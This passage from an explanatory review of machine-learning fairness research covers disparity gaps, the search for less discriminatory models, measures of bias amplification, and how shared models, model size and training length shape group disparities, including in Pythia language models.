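| Adult, sex, false negatives | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| New York mortgages, ethnicity, false negatives | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS, race, false positives | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The gap shrank only in the Adult data. In the other two cases, the average gap was already small and voting slightly increased it. Voting did remove the variation between single models, some of which had much larger gaps. In the Adult data, abstention also excluded cases that were hard to predict. The error rate was close to 40% for people who received no prediction and 8% for the rest.

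The published error rates may also understate the gaps. According to them, random forests missed 5.3% of high-earning women in Adult, while the forests that Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained missed about half. Only about 11% of the women in Adult are high earners, so 5.3% looks like the number of missed high earners divided by the number of all women. The published rate for men is 11.6%, and about 31% of men are high earners. If both rates were calculated this way, the forests missed about half of high-earning women and 38% of high-earning men. The gap would then be around 10 points in favour of men, while the published gap favours women.

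### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many equally accurate models that make different decisions. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that companies using algorithms for housing, employment or credit should have a duty to search among such models for one with a smaller disparity. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a company can almost certainly find one with some effort, unless its first model already had the smallest possible disparity.

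The argument builds on disparate-impact law. The old credit rules allowed a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group only if no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet the same business need (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The CFPB removed this test in April 2026, but KPMG (2026) reports that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged.

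Critics object that a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* answers with a rule for when to stop. The expected gain from one more model is at most the smallest gap found so far multiplied by the chance that the next model beats it. After 60 models, that chance averages 1 in 61. Because the first 60 might have been unlucky, the rule uses a more cautious limit,

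1 − ((*t* − 1)/*α* + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)),

where *t* is the number of models trained and *α* is the accepted risk that the limit fails. With *α* at 5%, the limit is 11% after 60 models and 4% after 200. In experiments on credit, employment and mortgage data, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 points between the best and worst models, but after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point on average. These models were trained on parts of samples of just 3,000 records, so a lender with millions of records might find less variation.

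A more serious objection is that the gain may not hold for new applicants. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 5 points, but the chosen model will still have a gap of 10 points when used on new applicants.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) tested this by choosing, from up to 100 candidates, the model with the smallest gap in selection rates, then measuring it on records not used for training or selection. The table shows the change in the gap compared with the average candidate, in percentage points, and how often the chosen model had the smallest gap on the new records.

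| Model and what varied | Adult, change in gap | Adult, best model chosen | German loans, change in gap | German loans, best model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 | 73% | −0.2 | 1% |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 | 64% | −1.4 | 2% |
| Random forest, training sample | −1.0 | 37% | −0.6 | 1% |
| Random forest, seed only | −0.6 | 30% | +0.2 | 0.4% |

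All the reductions in Adult were statistically significant, but none of the changes in the German data were. A random pick from 100 models would be the best one 1% of the time, so the search on the German data did little better than chance. That dataset is small, and its models already had small gaps. Even in Adult, changing only the seed reduced the gap by just 0.6 points.

Laufer and colleagues also caution against punishing a company for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. In the Adult experiment with random forests, a good-faith search passed over the best candidate more than half the time.

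## How training can amplify a small imbalance

Chance differences between training runs can favour either group. Training can also consistently push a model's output in one direction, so that it is further from an even split than its training data.

Suppose 1,000 photographs show a person cooking, and nothing visible shows whether the person is a woman or a man. In similar training photographs, 70% of the cooks were women. A classifier that picks the more likely answer predicts "woman" for all 1,000 and is right about 70% of the time. A model that answers at random, with a 70% chance of "woman", keeps the 70/30 split but is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Training for accuracy therefore leads to the first classifier, which turns a 70% share of women in the training data into 100% of its predictions. If 51% of the cooks in the training data were women, the classifier would still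 predict "woman" for every photograph.

Language models and image generators can avoid this effect because they usually draw their answers at random, but a language model can't if it is set to always choose the most likely next word.

Most photographs contain some clues. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how far the most accurate classifier overshoots when the clues are only partly informative. They assume that the clues follow bell curves with the same spread for both answers. If *p* is the share of the commoner answer and *D* is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, the classifier gives the commoner answer with probability

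1 − (1 − *p*) × Φ(*β* + *D*/2) − *p* × Φ(*β* − *D*/2), with *β* = −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *D*,

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The table applies this formula to the cooking photographs.

| Distance between the curves | Share of "woman" predictions when 70% are women |
|---|---|
| 0 (no clues) | 100% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 71% |

Better clues bring the predictions back towards the data. Without them, nobody can remove the overshoot except by making the classifier less accurate.

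Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that comes from gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. When training records were scarce, it gave too much weight to weakly informative features. If most of those features point towards the same answer, the model gives that answer too often, even when both answers are equally common in the data. The effect shrank with more records, and dropping the weak features reduced it without hurting accuracy.

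### Two measures of amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure that made bias amplification a research topic. They trained models on the imSitu and COCO photographs to guess the gender of the people shown together with the activity or the objects. For each activity, the bias score is

*b* = pictures of the activity with one gender / pictures of the activity with either gender.

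For each activity, amplification is the change in one gender's share of the pictures, from the training data to the model's predictions. The gender measured is the one with more than half of the activity's training pictures. The mean amplification is the average of these changes across activities. For cooking, women were 67% of the cooks in the training pictures and 84% in the model's predictions, an increase of 17 percentage points.

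Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification was 5.0 points for activities and 3.6 points for objects, and only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. The activity model's task was also hard, and the model labelled the activity and the people and things involved correctly only about 24% of the time. Leino and colleagues' formula predicts that a model will overshoot when most pictures are ambiguous to it.

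*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found that Zhao and colleagues' measure can have the wrong sign. Men make up about 71% of the people in COCO but appear in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, so ovens go with women more often than chance would predict. The measure treats ovens as associated with men because 56% is more than half. The model linked ovens with women even more strongly than the data did, and the measure recorded this as a 10-point reduction in bias.

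The measure also doesn't separate errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender. Men's share of pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men and predicted men too often in pictures with keyboards, so the increase came from how it guessed gender, not from guessing that men had keyboards.

Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure has one version for each kind of error. The version for errors about the label works as follows:

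1. For each group and label, subtract the actual share of the group with that label from the share for which the model predicts it.
2. Keep the sign if the group and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. Otherwise, reverse it.
3. Average the results over all groups and labels.

With two groups and one label, the result is half the change in the gap between the groups. The gap between the lender's groups is 15 points in base rates and 10.5 points in the scorecard's approval rates. The result is therefore −2.25 points, which means the scorecard reduces the difference in its data.

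Learners trained on the same records can increase or reduce an imbalance. In the Adult data, women are 0.36 times as likely as men to have high incomes. Mihalache (2024) trained three standard learners on these records for a bachelor's thesis, *From Data to Decision*, and the same ratio in their predictions ranged from 0.30 to 0.41.

Much of the amplification that Zhao and colleagues reported for objects came from a badly placed cut-off for labelling someone a man. Their model labelled 75.6% of the people in COCO as men, when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the two figures matched, and mean amplification on the test pictures fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction, which keeps the predicted gender ratio for each object close to the ratio in the training data, reduced amplification only to 2.1 points. The average can be near zero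 even if bias increases for some objects, because decreases for others can cancel it out.

An auditor cannot tell from either measure whether a model is fair. The directional measure, like the equal opportunity difference, is zero for a model that perfectly reproduces wrong labels. COMPAS risk scores show almost no amplification at most cut-offs, yet their false positive rates differ widely between racial groups.

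The score also depends on the baseline when there is no correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its answers amplified bias by 13.7 points compared with an even split between "he" and "she" and by 3.7 points compared with Wikipedia, but reduced it by 12.5 points compared with the US workforce. The apparent amplification in image generators similarly depended on the choice of training captions.

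### When a group is easier to recognise than the answer

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used the directional measure to find out when image classifiers amplify bias. The researchers divided small pictures of clothes, animals and other things into two arbitrary classes, "positive" and "negative", and inverted the colours of some pictures to create two groups. This let them choose how strongly group was associated with class.

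In one version, the researchers inverted the colours of 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. As a result, 80% of the pictures with normal colours were positive, compared with 20% of the inverted ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. A network that used only the colours would label every normal picture positive and every inverted one negative. It would be right 80% of the time, but the gap in its labels would be 100 points.

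In these experiments, the networks amplified the association at every intermediate strength. Training did not create an association where there was none, and it could not widen the gap when the colours already determined the class completely.

Hall and colleagues suspected that the networks amplified the association because inverted colours are easier to spot than the class. To test this, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. The networks dampened the association when the group's picture was the fainter of the two, and increasingly amplified it when that picture was the clearer one. A strong proxy in loan records, such as neighbourhood, might have a similar effect if it reveals an applicant's group more clearly than the other features reveal the chance of repayment.

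Amplification also varied with model size. It was high in the smallest networks, fell as networks grew and then rose again. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks can learn little except the colours, while large ones use the colours as well as the class to become more confident. Accuracy rose steadily with size, so the most accurate network was not the one that amplified least. Amplification was lowest when the penalty on large weights was almost three times as strong as the one that gave the highest accuracy.

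Amplification was lower when there was very little training data, and it also fell as the amount of data grew beyond a certain point. A network trained on too few pictures may not learn the association at all, so it can't amplify it.

### Easy groups and hard groups

Hall and colleagues' networks needed an association between group and class. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found a different kind of amplification in groups of equal size with the same mix of labels. They compared two ways of training on the same data:

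- Train a separate model on each group and measure the gap in accuracy between them.
- Train one shared model on both groups and measure its gap in accuracy between the groups.

The amplification factor is the gap between groups under a shared model divided by the gap under separate models. Suppose separate models are 95% accurate on group A and 85% on group B, while a shared model is 94% accurate on A and 80% on B. The gap grows from 10 points to 14, a factor of 1.4. This comparison fits the earlier definition of a learner's contribution because it changes the learner and keeps the data the same.

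Bell and Sagun expected factors above 1 because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. If simple patterns are enough for one group, a shared network may learn that group well and, as a result, learn the other less well. They built artificial groups from pairs of picture categories. A network can easily tell some pairs apart, such as flowers and aquatic mammals, but often confuses others, such as medium-sized mammals and carnivores.

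The factor was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much older and simpler one. LeNet was far less accurate, so its gap may be smaller only because it did badly on both groups. Making ResNet-18 wider lowered its factor almost to 1, and penalising it for reacting sharply to small changes in a picture lowered it below 1.

The researchers also tried to predict from the data alone which categories a network would confuse. They measured how far apart the average pictures of two categories were, but this distance explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. They tried only one such measure, so a better one may exist.

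The effect also appeared when Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to guess ages from photographs of faces, with equal numbers of faces and the same mix of ages in each racial category. The model was least accurate for faces that annotators had labelled Black. In all but one comparison with another category, this accuracy gap was wider than the gap between models trained separately on each category. For faces labelled white, the shared model's gaps were narrower than those between the separate models. An auditor who knew only that the dataset was balanced could not have predicted either result.

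Adding photographs until the Black category was 1.6 times as large as each of the others narrowed that category's gaps. Showing the network the existing photographs of Black people twice as often narrowed them less.

### A theory of shared and separate models

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, turned this comparison into a mathematical theory. It predicts the gaps of the shared and separate models from properties of the data and the learner:

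1. There are two groups. In each, the outcome is a weighted sum of *d* features plus random noise. The groups can differ in size, in the true weights, in how much their features vary and in how noisy their outcomes are.
2. The model combines the *d* features into *m* random mixtures and learns one weight for each mixture. The number *m* represents the size of the model. This is a simplified version of a neural network with one hidden layer.
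3. The learner is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty, *λ* times the sum of the squared weights.
4. One shared model learns from all *n* records, and two separate models learn from one group each.
5. For each model and group, *R* is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome without its noise.

The amplification ratio is then

|*R*(shared model, B) − *R*(shared model, A)| / |*R*(B's own model, B) − *R*(A's own model, A)|.

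A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model widens the gap. Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for each *R* that become exact as *n*, *d* and *m* grow together. In that limit, these numbers affect the results only through the ratios of features to records (*d*/*n*) and weights to records (*m*/*n*).

A case with one feature shows why groups of equal size can still have unequal errors. Suppose the feature has an average of zero in both groups and a variance of 2 in group A and 1 in group B. Its true weight is 1 in A and 0 in B. With unlimited data and no noise, a separate model for each group makes no errors. A shared model must use one weight for both groups, and the squared error is lowest when that weight is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/3 = 2/3. The expected error is then 2 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.22 for group A and 1 × (2/3)² ≈ 0.44 for group B. Group A has more influence on the shared weight because its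 feature varies more.

Limited data are a second source of disparity. Noise in the training records shifts the learned weights away from their true values, and the same shift causes larger errors in the group whose features vary more. The shifts are largest when a model has just enough weights to fit every training record exactly, because fitting the noise then requires extreme weights. Errors fall again in larger models, a pattern known as double descent.

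This critical size is smaller for separate models because each has fewer records to fit. The table illustrates the theory's main predictions for weak penalties, using 1,000 records split equally between the groups.

| Features | Weights | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | Very few | About 1 |
| More than 500 | 500 | Below 1 |
| More than 1,000 | 1,000 | Above 1, at its peak |
| About 1,000 | Far more than 1,000 | Far above 1 |
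| Well above 1,000 | Far more than 1,000 | Above 1 |

In the second row, the ratio is low because the separate models are at their critical size and have a very large gap, so the low ratio doesn't necessarily mean the shared model is fair. In the fourth row, adding weights doesn't help because mixing 1,000 features can't create more than 1,000 independent ones, so the shared model stays near its critical size.

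Regularisation, the penalty *λ*, prevents extreme weights. With a very strong penalty, every model predicts almost the same value for everyone, so sharing makes no difference and the ratio is close to 1. As the penalty weakens, the ratio generally rises above 1 in models with more weights than records and falls below 1 in models with fewer. When a model has about as many weights as records, the ratio first falls and then rises, so a moderate penalty can be best.

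Subramonian and colleagues' simulations of ridge regression closely matched the formulas, although the results varied more between runs when the gaps were large. They also trained image networks on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, with 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones mislabelled. The theory predicts that separate networks for each colour will differ greatly in accuracy, while a shared network can learn from the cleaner red digits and do about equally well on both colours. The results over ten random seeds matched this prediction.

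The digit experiment confirms only the prediction that sharing reduces the gap in a real network. It is a weaker test than the simulations because it checks the direction of the effect, while they checked the predicted sizes.

The theory assumes that features roughly follow a normal distribution, that none are missing and that the model is linear. Linear models of this kind often can't reproduce even a single unit of an ordinary neural network. The theory also assumes that noise is equally likely to raise or lower the outcomes, so it doesn't cover one-sided errors like those of the lender's careless clerk. It predicts squared errors, which don't directly give a gap in approvals.

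The ratio can also mislead because it doesn't show which group is worse off. If separate models favoured group A and a shared model favoured group B by the same amount, the ratio would be 1. Training separate models is also not an easy remedy for a lender, since it means using the protected attribute.

### The favoured group can change during training

A model's disparity also depends on when training stops. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives equations for how a linear classifier's errors on two groups change as it learns from one new example at a time. As in Subramonian and colleagues' theory, each group has its own true rule and spread of features.

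In one of their examples, the larger group makes up 75% of the data and its features have a standard deviation of 0.32. The smaller group's features have a standard deviation of 0.71. Training has three phases:

1. The classifier first learns a shortcut based on which label is commoner in each group. This helps the larger group, whose labels are more lopsided.
2. It then improves faster on the smaller group, because larger feature values produce larger adjustments to the weights.
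3. In the end, it favours the group with the higher product of share and standard deviation. This is the larger group, with 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.24 compared with 0.25 × 0.71 = 0.18.

The model would favour the smaller group if a developer stopped training in the second phase, but the larger group if training ran to the end.

Jain and colleagues found similar reversals in small neural networks. In one experiment, the network had to detect whether a handwritten digit was rotated, and one group of digits made up 10% of the data but had much stronger contrast. The network did better on that group at first and worse later. In another experiment, with colour photographs, they varied each group's share of the data, and this barely affected the errors until near the end of training. A balance index would therefore be of little use for predicting disparity in a network whose training stopped early.

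Researchers disagree about whether stopping early is good or bad for fairness. In Hall and colleagues' main experiment, amplification was strongest at the start and fell as the network learned to recognise the class, though it rose slightly near the end. When they swapped the roles of class and group, so that the class was easier to recognise, the network dampened the association at first. Bell and Sagun's amplification factor also peaked early, at about 1.2. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can come close to a model that has learned only the majority's patterns, and that learning the minority's patterns requires at least a certain amount of further training.

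For models with more weights than records, Subramonian and colleagues predict the opposite, that amplification grows as training continues. They approximated longer training with a weaker penalty instead of following training step by step. All features within a group also varied equally in their analysis, so the model had no easy patterns to learn first. This may be why their theory has no early peak.

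### Evidence from language models

Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, looked for similar changes in two Pythia language models by testing versions saved at different points in training. Each question described two workers, used a pronoun that clearly referred to one of them, and asked for the gender of one worker. The possible answers were "male", "female" and "not specified".

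After about 80,000 training steps, the model with 6.9 billion parameters became better at questions whose answer was "male", and more confident about them, than at those whose answer was "female". Stopping training at that point would have reduced the difference on the fairness measure from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on a general language test by 1.7%. When the right answer was "not specified", the larger model also guessed a gender more often than a model with 160 million parameters did.

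These results support Jain and colleagues' claim that disparities can change suddenly or late, but they don't test the equations. The five random seeds in the study changed only the order of the answer options, and all the saved versions of the large model came from one training run. Van der Wal and colleagues found that gender bias scores vary widely between Pythia models trained with different seeds, so in a second run the gap might open at a different point, or not at all.

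Larger language models may amplify imbalance more than smaller ones, but the evidence is indirect. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger bias in larger models and slightly weaker bias in models tuned to follow instructions. It covers attitudes to politicians, countries and companies rather than protected attributes, and it doesn't compare this bias with the skew in the models' training data.

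Nobody appears to have tested the theories' formulas on a large language model. A test would require estimates of how features vary and how noisy the outcomes are in each group, and it's unclear how to define either quantity for a trillion words of text.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that AI research as a whole has this problem. Developers can forecast a language model's overall training error from its size and computing budget, but they have no theory for predicting its biases from its data, so attempts to make models fairer still rely on trial and error. The researchers judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training to produce the property from the start.

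Their assessment is right for large models but too sweeping for simple ones. When they discuss fairness, they describe Hall and colleagues' experiments as limited to classifiers in controlled settings, but they don't mention the theories of Subramonian or Jain. Both theories predict a disparity from properties of the data and the learner, and their predictions match simulations. The theories meet the first standard for linear models and partly for small networks.

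Biderman and colleagues give an example of an unsolved design problem. A developer wants an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as they work in it, and has to decide what share of the training pictures should show women. The paper cites several studies as evidence that matching the workforce isn't enough, but two of them support the point less clearly than the citation suggests. Most of the amplification for objects in Zhao and colleagues' study disappeared with a better cut-off, and most of the amplification in Seshadri and colleagues' study disappeared when the prompts matched the training captions. Matching the workforce might therefore come close to the developer's goal if the training captions resembled what users type, but nobody has trained a generator to test this.

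The Pythia study shows how far researchers are from being able to predict a gap before it opens. Patel and colleagues identified step 80,000 as a good place to stop only after they had examined the rest of the run, but a developer training the same model would have needed a warning before the gap opened.
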